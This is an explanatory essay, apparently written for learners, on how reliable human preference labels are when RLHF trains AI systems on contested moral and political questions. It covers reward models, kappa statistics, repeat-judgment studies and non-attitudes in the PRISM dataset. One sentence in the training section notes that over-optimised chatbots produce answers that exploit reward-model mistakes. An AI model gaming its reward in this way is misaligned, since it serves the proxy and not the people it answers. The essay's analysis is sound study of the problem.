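# How reliable is human feedback on contested value questions when AI systems learn from preferences?

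## How does a person's judgment become a training signal, and what would make it reliable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and developers then adjust the original system until its answers score well with the second model. Developers use this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A game-playing program can be trained on the game's score, but a chatbot's answer should be accurate, polite, honest about doubt, safe, and as long as the question needs. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to work from 2017 in which people compared short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. By 2022, RLHF had produced language models that people preferred to much larger ones trained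 without it.

Raters (also called annotators or labellers) supply these judgments. Often they judge something close to plain quality, such as which of two summaries leaves out the main point. On moral and political questions, their choice also depends on what they think is right, and it is much less obvious what a reliable judgment would be.

### From a choice to a trained model

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI published 986 prompts on value-laden subjects and criteria for a good answer, many of them written by members of the public. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without risking a lawsuit. Suppose a chatbot drafts two answers that both warn of the legal penalties for such discrimination. Answer 1 adds that the discrimination is wrong, while Answer 2 keeps a neutral tone and makes no moral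 judgment. The published criteria support both answers, because a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone without scolding or approval both have positive average scores.

The developer shows the pair to a rater and asks which answer is better. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that raters often get few instructions beyond that. The dataset then stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as a preference label. Labels can also be scores, rankings, or notes that an answer breaks a rule. Hitzig and colleagues had people rank four answers at a time, and each ranking can be converted into six pairs.

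Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a single number, its reward. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the rater picks answer 1. The chance is about 86% if answer 1's reward is 1.8 higher and about 14% if it is 1.8 lower. Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

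Training adjusts the rewards to fit the labels, using logistic regression on differences in reward. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If answer 1's reward is 1.8 higher than answer 2's and the rater chose answer 1, the penalty is 0.15 and the gap hardly changes. If the rater chose answer 2, the penalty is 1.95 and the correction to the gap is about six times as strong. The label doesn't record the rater's reason, so someone who picked answer 1 for its moral objection and someone who picked it because it was longer produce the same label. Each answer also gets a single reward, however divided the raters were.

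In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, so developers charge a price for drifting away from the model they started with:

maximise the average of: reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. The problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). Suppose a chatbot at first gives the manager either answer equally often, and the reward for answer 1 is 1.8 higher. With the same rater labels, the ideal trained model gives answer 1 about 86% of the time if the developer sets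 β to 1, and about 97% of the time if the developer sets it to 0.5.

Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, using a loss derived from the same formula. AI judges now supply many labels too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of both human and AI labels in training data, reward signals and evaluation. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the rater. But no automatic check can determine whether the manager should get a moral objection, and an AI judge's answer still depends on the judgment of whoever trained it and wrote its instructions.

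### What "reliable" can mean

People produce preference labels under particular instructions, in a particular culture, and often in a hurry, so the labels are not ground truth. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that for these labels to work, RLHF has to assume that the rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal where raters disagree. They think these assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better. On contested questions any of them can fail, and no single statistic would catch all the failures.

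Self-consistency, which psychologists call test-retest reliability, is how often a rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. To measure it for the manager's prompt, a researcher would show the rater the same pair of answers some weeks later and see whether they still pick answer 1. A rater who switches may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or had no opinion to begin with.

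Agreement between raters is how often different people give the same judgment on the same item. Raters who are each perfectly consistent can still disagree with each other about everything, and inconsistency lowers agreement even among people who share a view. Suppose two raters have identical opinions, but each accidentally chooses against their own view on a random 10% of two-way choices. They will agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), which is also how often each would repeat their own earlier answer. Someone who saw only the 18% of disagreements could easily mistake them for a difference in values. Distinguishing random error from a difference in values requires giving the same rater the same item more than once, and adding a second rater is no substitute. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an audit of AI evaluation papers, found four that confused these designs by applying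 statistics for agreement between raters to repeated runs of a single model.

Validity is whether a label measures what its users think it measures. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This rater may well make the same choices if shown the same pairs a month later, because the choices reflect a real preference. But if the developer meant "helpful" to include emotional support, say for someone recently bereaved, the labels consistently measure the wrong thing. Repeating the items won't expose this problem, so researchers have to ask raters how they understand the word, or test whether the same item works differently in different groups.

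A second rater may not expose the first rater's error. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, notes that a team can agree perfectly while sharing a bias or a misconception. In RLHF, raters have a familiar bias towards long answers, which look more helpful than they are. If every rater has this bias, they will agree closely, and the reward model will score padding highly.

### Correcting agreement for chance

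Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people who toss coins will match half the time. The usual correction is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each kept their own overall proportions of labels but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

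Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and agree on 80. If each says "acceptable" half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If each says it 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02 / 0.18, or about −0.11.

| Out of 100 answers | Each says "acceptable" 50 times | Each says "acceptable" 90 times |
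|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 40 | 80 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 40 | 0 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The zero in the right-hand column explains the odd result. Each rater in that column flagged ten answers as unacceptable, but never the same one. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* likewise reports a negative kappa when all the agreement falls in a single category. This kind of 80% agreement is useless to anyone who wants labels to catch bad answers.

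The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analyzed the decisions of two veterinary examiners who had checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs (88%), yet kappa was 0.18 because they had passed nearly every dog. When the researchers altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

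A kappa score means little unless readers also know how often raters used each label. A common rule of thumb, repeated in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics for language research, recommends comparing scores with each other rather than treating them as absolute grades. Reporting only raw agreement, as five papers in the *Measurement Without Validity* audit did, is worse than reporting kappa alone. In one of those papers, 40 contractors ranked model outputs and agreed 72 to 77% of the time. For comparison, raters in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of AI judging, picked the same winner in 72.1% of head-to-head comparisons, and their kappa was 0.421.

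Pooling raters' grades makes them more reliable, up to a point. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, individual raters' grades reached only 0.571 on a coefficient related to kappa, below the level that its author regards as reliable, while panel averages reached 0.802 on a similar scale. Averaging reduces the effect of raters' mistakes but doesn't resolve their differences of opinion, so even a very stable average may be a midpoint between two camps that matches nobody's view.

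### What makes a value question contested

A value question is contested when informed people disagree about it because they hold or weigh values differently, and not only because they know different facts. Another *CoVal* prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Two people may disagree because only one of them expects it to make people work less, and good enough trials could in principle settle that. But even if they agreed on the size of the effect, they may still disagree about whether ending hunger justifies a small fall in employment, which no trial will settle. Most real prompts involve both kinds of disagreement.

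The political philosopher John Rawls used the term "burdens of judgment" for the reasons why well-informed, reflective and sincere people still disagree. As the Niskanen Center's *The Why and How of Reasonable Disagreement* summarises them, the evidence is often complex and conflicting, people who agree on which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, concepts are vague and break down in hard cases, and each person's experience shapes how they weigh values. The manager's prompt fits this description well, because two raters may both care about candour and dislike preaching but disagree about which matters more.

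Low agreement on such a question is therefore weak evidence of careless raters. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement. In the manager's case, a rater who overlooked the legal warning in answer 2 has made an error, which calls for better training and quality control. If two raters told to pick the less harmful answer have different victims in mind (the manager who gets a lecture or the women who don't get the job), the instruction is ambiguous and needs rewriting. If two raters understand the instruction identically but differ over whether a chatbot should moralise, they disagree about values, and someone has to decide whose view counts. A majority vote treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, because clarifying an instruction often means taking a side. For example, anyone who defines "harmful" for the manager's prompt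 has to choose between harm to the manager and harm to the women.

### Three ways for feedback to be concrete

If people's judgments about values are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask them about something more concrete, but "concrete" can mean at least three things.

One is the thing judged, which may be a case or a principle. The manager's two answers are a case; "a chatbot should not moralise" is a principle. When OpenAI consulted the public in 2025 about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, it asked participants to judge particular prompts and answers rather than comment on the whole text. It could then compare their judgments with its principles. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction. It sorts feedback along nine dimensions, one of which runs from single instances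 of behaviour to general features. With a household robot, a score for one action is feedback on an instance, while a preference for the yellow tablecloth in summer is feedback on a feature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the same attribute "abstraction".

The criterion, or the standard that the rater applies, can also be concrete. For the same case, a rater might be asked which answer is less harmful, or whether an answer repeats the stereotype that women are too emotional. The second question is narrower and leaves less to interpretation, but even fairly specific wording has gaps. For example, Oesterling and colleagues mention a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. *CoVal* consists largely of rubrics, which are lists of specific things that the answer to one particular prompt should do or avoid.

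A rater can give a bare choice between answers or state the values behind it. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid alarming them, and the reply a rater prefers depends on how the rater ranks these three aims. The label records the preferred reply but not the ranking. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) likewise criticizes current methods for recording that one answer is better but not why. Hitzig and colleagues tried to recover the reasons by asking participants, after they ranked the answers, to score criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. This takes more effort, since simple formats, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) observes, are easier to collect but carry less information. It is also debatable which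 format is more concrete, because a list of values makes the reasons explicit but is more general than a definite choice between two texts.

These properties can vary independently. For an ordinary RLHF label, a rater judges a concrete case by a broad criterion and gives only a choice. Replacing "which answer is less harmful?" with a rubric that raters score item by item changes both the criterion and the form of the answer. If agreement then improves, that alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

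## Does the same person judge the same moral case the same way twice?

People usually judge the same moral case the same way twice, but they contradict themselves on hard cases often enough to limit what any system can learn from them. The most direct evidence comes from studies of kidney allocation, in which participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave the same people such choices on up to ten days over two weeks.

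### The kidney studies

In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose who should get the kidney. Most pairs were random combinations of features, but the same six appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeated pairs. In one of the six, patient A had waited longer (five years against three) and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain more years of life (20 against 10) and could work longer hours afterwards. A was underweight and B was obese. Participants split almost evenly on this pair, choosing A in 53% of all answers.

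In the larger of two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people repeated their usual choice, on average, about 99% of the time or more on three pairs with an obvious answer, and 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs. The other experiment had 19 people and used simpler descriptions. Only one of its pairs proved really controversial, and people repeated their usual choice on that pair 90% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate of changed answers on controversial cases as 10–18%, but their figures for individual cases range only from 10% to 14%.

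Accidental clicks can explain few of these changes. In the larger experiment, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. The changes were also widespread, since only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a bigger version with five planned sessions, about two days apart. They described patients by eight features, including past violent crimes, drinking, and the risk that the body would reject the kidney. Each session again had 60 pairs, and the same six pairs, designed to differ in difficulty, appeared twice per session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, each patient had two features in their favour and the other four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each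 patient. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, least often on the two easiest pairs.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed the three valid sessions that the analysis required, and only 132 completed all five. People who return for a third session of hypothetical kidney decisions are probably more conscientious than people who don't, so ordinary paid raters may well be less consistent than the study suggests. Participants in both studies were also laypeople with nothing at stake, and doctors or patients might be more or less consistent.

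### What a stability score means

Both teams score each person on each repeated case in the same way:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the case

Someone who picks patient A in eight of ten showings scores 80%. The score can't fall below 50%, because one of the two answers must make up at least half of the total. With few showings, the score also makes people who waver look more consistent than they are. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would average about 66% over six showings, since chance usually produces an uneven split.

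Stability, or how often someone gives their usual answer, is usually higher than their chance of giving the same answer twice. Like the error-prone raters in the earlier example, someone who departs from their usual answer a random 10% of the time will contradict themselves on 18% of pairs of answers. At 80% stability, the figure is 32%. Departure rates of 6–20% can therefore mean that people contradict themselves on roughly 11–32% of pairs. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because some people are more stable than others. If half of a group never waver and the other half are 80% stable, average stability is 90%, but the group's members contradict themselves on 16% of pairs rather than 18%.

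Inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict a person's judgments. For the person who is 90% stable, a model does best by predicting the usual answer every time, which makes it right 90% of the time. More data or a larger model won't improve on this unless the model has access to whatever causes the other 10%, such as the person's mood or the order of the features on the screen. A model that imitated the inconsistency by predicting the rarer answer at random 10% of the time would match the person only 82% of the time. An accuracy of 80% may therefore be the best possible on a case where people are 80% stable, but it would be a failure on an obvious case.

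In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% chance of preferring one answer corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2, and an 80% chance to a gap of about 1.4. If a reward model were fitted to one person's repeated choices, less consistent choices would therefore produce a smaller gap, which represents a weaker preference, even if that person felt strongly each time.

### Hesitation over close calls

People mostly change their answers when neither patient seems to them to have a much stronger claim. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each participant's answers how much weight they gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The number of features on which the patients differed mattered much less. One of the obvious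 pairs differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and people's answers to it were still 99% stable. A pair becomes hard when the features favoring one patient carry about as much weight as those favoring the other.

Keswani and colleagues also found that people's answers were less stable on difficult cases, measuring difficulty by a similar gap in scores, but part of this link may be an artefact. This kind of model fits smaller weights to someone who answers erratically, which makes every case appear difficult for them. Boerstler and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, so their correlation is more convincing.

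Inconsistent answers seem to reflect hesitation more than haste or carelessness. On the pair described above, participants in the larger of Boerstler's experiments took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over answers that matched it. The other two controversial pairs showed the same pattern. Keswani and colleagues also found somewhat lower stability where people took longer, and among people who considered more features. However, neither team manipulated difficulty or time in a way that could establish the cause.

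Close calls are the most informative cases for learning a person's values, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, but they are also where the answers are least dependable. Easy cases reveal little about how someone trades years of life against time on a waiting list, because almost any set of weights leads to the same choice.

### Do the priorities change too?

A person may answer the same case differently because their priorities leave it nearly tied, or because their priorities have changed. To look for changes in priorities, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers from each session. They then applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients. They measured model stability by how often the two models chose the same patient, with a correction for chance similar to the one in kappa. Stability was lower between sessions further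 apart, but the correlation was only −0.12.

Sixty answers are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so two models of the same person will differ even if the person hasn't changed. To measure this error in their own data, Boerstler and colleagues invented a decision-maker who follows fixed rules, favouring whoever has waited longer, then breaking ties by who has more elderly dependants, and so on. Models of this decision-maker fitted to different sessions agreed on 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for models of real participants. More than half of the apparent change in people's priorities may therefore be fitting error, but real people were still clearly less consistent than the invented decision-maker.

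In the same experiment, models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only slightly less than models of the same person built from different sessions. The true gap between how often people agree with themselves and with strangers is probably larger, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the same-person models used one session each and so had more fitting error.

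Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on both response stability and model stability. Of these, 147 were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. People with stable answers tended to rely increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. People who were unstable on both used the most features, kept changing how much weight they gave them, and decided faster than people whose answers varied even though their priorities stayed steady. Some of those who were unstable on both may simply have been less careful.

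The people who were unstable on both measures were also the hardest to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. With a network built on the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but that model did worse for every group. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the networks learned badly, because the highest accuracy a model can reach is 14 points lower for someone who is 80% stable than for someone who is 94% stable.

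When the researchers trained a network on a single session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the most unstable group rose over time in three of four tests. If these people had only wavered randomly around fixed priorities, the error rate would have stayed flat, so some of them must have gradually changed their priorities, or at least how they approached the task.

### Are general moral statements any steadier?

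Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six actions in sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In one dilemma, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a bystander can divert it into a room with one. Participants rated each action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), then rated it again 6 to 8 days later.

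About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, reversing the person's verdict. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill a patient for their organs to 20% for the gas dilemma. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so most weren't slight shifts across the midpoint. Reversals were also spread across many people: 33% reversed their verdict on one dilemma and 16% on two, while 46% never did.

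The 14% reversal rate counts how often a person's two answers contradicted each other, so it isn't directly comparable to the kidney results, though the figures are similar. Someone who gave their usual answer about 92% of the time would contradict themselves at this rate, so these verdicts were somewhat steadier than choices on the controversial kidney pairs. The scale may have helped because it let people answer "neither", and about another 11% of ratings moved onto or off that midpoint.

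Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, predicted that people would be steadier about general principles than about specific cases, such as those involving gas leaks or surgeons who kill. He tested this with items from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how far people agree with statements about matters such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One item calls hurting a defenceless animal one of the worst things a person could do. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith had already collected the answers in a survey of 127 people.

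| | Sacrificial dilemmas | General moral statements |
|---|---|---|
| People | 241 | 127 |
| Time from first to second answer | 6–8 days | about 2.5 years |
| Answers reversed | 14% | 13–20%, depending on the moral area |
| Time from second to third answer | 6–8 days | about 1 year |
| Answers reversed | 12% | 10–15%, depending on the moral area |

The abstract statements were no more stable on these figures, but the times between tests differ too much for the comparison to settle much. Similar reversal rates for abstract statements over 2.5 years and dilemmas over a week could mean that people's answers to abstract statements are much steadier. Or most reversals could be momentary noise, which would be about as common after a week as after several years. Rehren gives some support to the second explanation, because two other studies repeated the questionnaire after about a month and found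 correlations broadly similar to those in the multi-year survey.

People's answers to such statements can also vary within minutes. In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) had students complete a version of the questionnaire six times in one sitting of 20 to 25 minutes, marking their answers with a slider. The answers of the 66 students in the analysis varied even though they had received no new information. However, a slider records even changes too small to reverse a verdict, and answers varied much more between students than within each student.

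A fair test would give the same people both kinds of item, on the same scale and at the same interval. Even that test would measure only stability, and people may consistently endorse a principle while consistently judging cases in ways that contradict it.

### Did people change their minds for reasons?

People ought to change a moral judgment when they hear a good argument or notice that it clashes with something else they believe. If most reversals happened for such reasons, they would be a sign of good judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for evidence of this by bringing 241 of their participants back for a third round, on the assumption that people who change their minds for a reason should usually stick with the new judgment.

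People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third, as you would expect if certain dilemmas were toss-ups for certain people. Most changes apparently didn't reflect a lasting change of mind.

Rehren also measured the size and direction of the changes. On average, people undid about 39% of a shift the next time they rated the dilemma. If ratings only scattered around a fixed opinion, people would undo 50% on average, because odd first ratings and odd second ratings would contribute equally to the shifts, and only the part due to the second would disappear at the third rating. If every shift were permanent and later shifts were unrelated to it, people would undo none of it. The 39% figure therefore suggests that most of the movement was temporary, but not all.

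The participants' own accounts support the same conclusion. In the third round, 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people made less than a fifth of the reversals. A tendency towards open-minded thinking didn't predict reversals, and two other measures of reflective thinking predicted them only weakly, in opposite directions.

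This evidence counts against the view that people change their verdicts mainly for reasons, but it doesn't rule it out. Rehren acknowledges that someone might carefully reconsider a dilemma after the first round and again after the second. People are also poor at reporting why they made a judgment. A better test would show some participants arguments against their first verdict and compare them with participants who saw none.

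### How to tell a change of mind from noise

Response stability can't show whether someone changed their mind, because it ignores the order of the answers. If two people each see a case six times, and one answers A, A, A, B, B, B while the other answers A, B, A, B, A, B, both score 50%, but only the first looks like someone who changed their mind. Even that pattern is weak evidence, because three answers of each kind in random order have a one in ten chance of forming two unbroken blocks.

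Repeating a case within a session helps separate noise from changes over time. Sessions in the study by Keswani and colleagues lasted about 22 minutes on average, which leaves little time for people to reconsider their moral outlook. The rate of contradiction within a session is therefore a rough measure of noise, and a higher rate between sessions would suggest that something had changed in the meantime. The overall stability score combines contradictions within and between sessions.

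Changes in a person's answers can also follow a pattern without reflecting any thought. Surdina and Sanborn found that their students' answers on harm and fairness tended to change together, and separately from those on loyalty, authority and purity. Random error in placing a slider wouldn't produce that pattern, but a passing mood might. *Ethical choice reversals*, by Hao and Lewis, shows that people's choices between the interests of different individuals or groups can reverse systematically with the context, as choices between gambles do. These reversals are predictable even though the person has no better reason for one choice than for the other.

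Something similar happens outside ethics. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently, largely because the same sequence of labels began one step earlier or later. Simply counting mismatched labels would make the expert look far more erratic than they were. Because the study had only one reader, it shows only that such patterns can occur.

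### Which answer should a system follow?

How a system should treat a person's changed answers depends on why they changed. If the person reached a new view by thinking the case through, the system should follow the later answer. If the changes are noise, the latest answer is no better than the first, and the system should combine them. For someone who gives their settled view 80% of the time, the majority of three answers will match that view about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%.

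Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who sees no real difference between two patients can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without changing their principles. In that case, neither answer deserves special weight. But the choice matters to the patients, and a system trained on Monday's answer would favour one of them only because of when the question was asked. It would be better to record the case as a near-tie and settle it by an explicit rule.

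The same choices often fit several explanations. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study relied on fewer features over time. If they were tired, the system should prefer the answers they gave earlier, when they still considered everything. If they were working out what mattered to them, it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. But their data suggest caution about stated reasons too, because the participants with the most stable answers said that more features mattered to them than their choices revealed.

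Random changes in people's answers matter less for a system that serves a whole population, because they partly cancel out. In the pair that split 53% to 47%, if everyone departed from their usual answer at the average rate of 14%, the share who usually favoured patient A would be about 54%. Noise of this kind pulls a majority towards 50% without reversing it, so the small sample of 52 people is a bigger worry. Changes that push everyone in the same direction, such as the effects of context, don't cancel out.

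Preference surveys for AI systems almost always ask each person a question only once, so developers can't tell any of these cases apart. Developers who do have repeated answers could give consistent raters more influence. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that scores raters on how much they agree with themselves and with others, in adjustable proportions. On contested questions, this score can wrongly penalise people with steady minority views, because they disagree with others, and people who see merit on both sides, because their own answers vary. Repeating a few easy items would catch careless raters without penalising those who change their answers on hard ones.

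## Do raters of chatbot answers hold the preferences they report?

Some raters change their answers because they never had an opinion. In a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some preference labels record no preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine raters' views.

If a task demands a choice, people without a preference still produce labels, and these look like everyone else's.

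If raters disagree because their values differ, a developer can train a model that represents several views or adapts to each user. But these methods would train the model to reproduce arbitrary answers if the raters had no views to begin with.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same policy questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise later survey research which found that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results shift sharply when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. Even well-informed people give non-attitudes on questions they have never considered.

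The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they may choose option A over option B but rate B higher on a scale. They also choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. Their answers aren't random, but they depend on details that shouldn't matter.

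John Zaller, another political scientist, proposed in 1992 that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the few that are salient at the time. Take a chatbot that was asked whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model and replied that it had no strong opinion. A rater could find this reply balanced or evasive. Suppose the rater has ten considerations about it, six of them favourable, and each time follows the majority of three random draws. They will approve of the reply 65% of the time, and if they judge it twice, their two judgments will differ 46% of the time. With nine favourable considerations, the two judgments would differ only 5% of the time.

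Repeating a question enough times would reveal the real leaning of a rater like this, but someone with a non-attitude has no leaning to reveal.

### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types. Non-attitudes change at random when a rater sees the same item again, and developers should drop them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences change when someone rewords the item without changing its meaning, so developers should write better questions. Measurement artefacts come from the task, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or different groups read "helpful" differently, and developers should fix the task. Genuine preferences stay the same when the item is repeated or reworded, fit the person's other attitudes, and predict what the person does.

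The tests don't separate these types cleanly. Someone torn evenly between two considerations will reverse their answer as often as someone with no opinion, and according to the paper's appendix, repeating items can't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A consistent answer doesn't prove that the rater has an opinion, either. A rater with no view who always picks the answer on the left will pass the test if the same pair is repeated in the same order. Swapping the two answers would expose that habit, but not a habit of always picking the longer one.

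### The same answer scored twice

The researchers looked for non-attitudes in a real dataset, PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to chat with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject. Participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see.

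Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of the pairs (20%), and the average difference in those 136 pairs was 34 points.

That 20% is an unreliable measure of inconsistency. All but one of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but in 70 of them the chatbot's answers differed at least slightly, so the rater may have had a reason to score them differently. The researchers chose the 15-point threshold because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of them will exceed that threshold and count as inconsistent, even if all the shifts are small.

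The researchers then kept only the pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, which they sorted by type:

| Type | Cases | Example of one rater's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The neutral reply about Kanye West: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
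| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

The reply to the greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", was rated at both ends of the scale, and it is hard to think of a preference that would explain this.

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so the 57% doesn't show that most labels, or even most repeated labels, are non-attitudes. They acknowledge that this selection prevents them from estimating how common each type is. To do that, they would also need to count the exact repeats that people scored consistently.

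Sorting the cases also required interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar formulas as non-attitudes, but none of the four value-laden cases. They regard this strong link between content and type as support for their categories. But the link is partly a product of their method, because they judged from the content whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. Converse found his non-attitudes in answers to policy questions, and this method would probably have classified those answers as constructed preferences. On contested value questions, the evidence from exact repeats therefore consists of four cases, and their classification depended largely on the researchers' assumptions.

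PRISM's design may explain some of the gaps more simply. In the first turn of a conversation, participants scored answers from up to four models together. A rater with steady tastes could therefore score the same plain greeting much higher beside a broken reply than beside a warmer one. Reward models usually learn from how the answers rank, and a fall from 95 to 78 doesn't change the ranking if the other answer scored 40. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers set the threshold at a difference large enough to reverse a ranking, but they used fixed cut-offs in their own analysis.

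Some of the 44 cases may be identical answers that appeared side by side. After the first turn, participants continued with their favourite model and scored two of its answers at a time, and short answers from one model can easily be word for word the same. Several of the published repeats come from the middle of a conversation, including a reply to someone thanking the chatbot for advice, and few people would type exactly the same message in two separate chats. Scoring identical answers differently when they appear together is odd, but it isn't a change of opinion over time. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could also come from a slider left in the middle.

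### Why the typical rater seems to do much worse

The paper's appendix reports a more alarming figure, that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This can't refer to the same 683 pairs. Only 103 of the roughly 388 people who scored those pairs were inconsistent on any of them, so the median rate for the whole group is zero.

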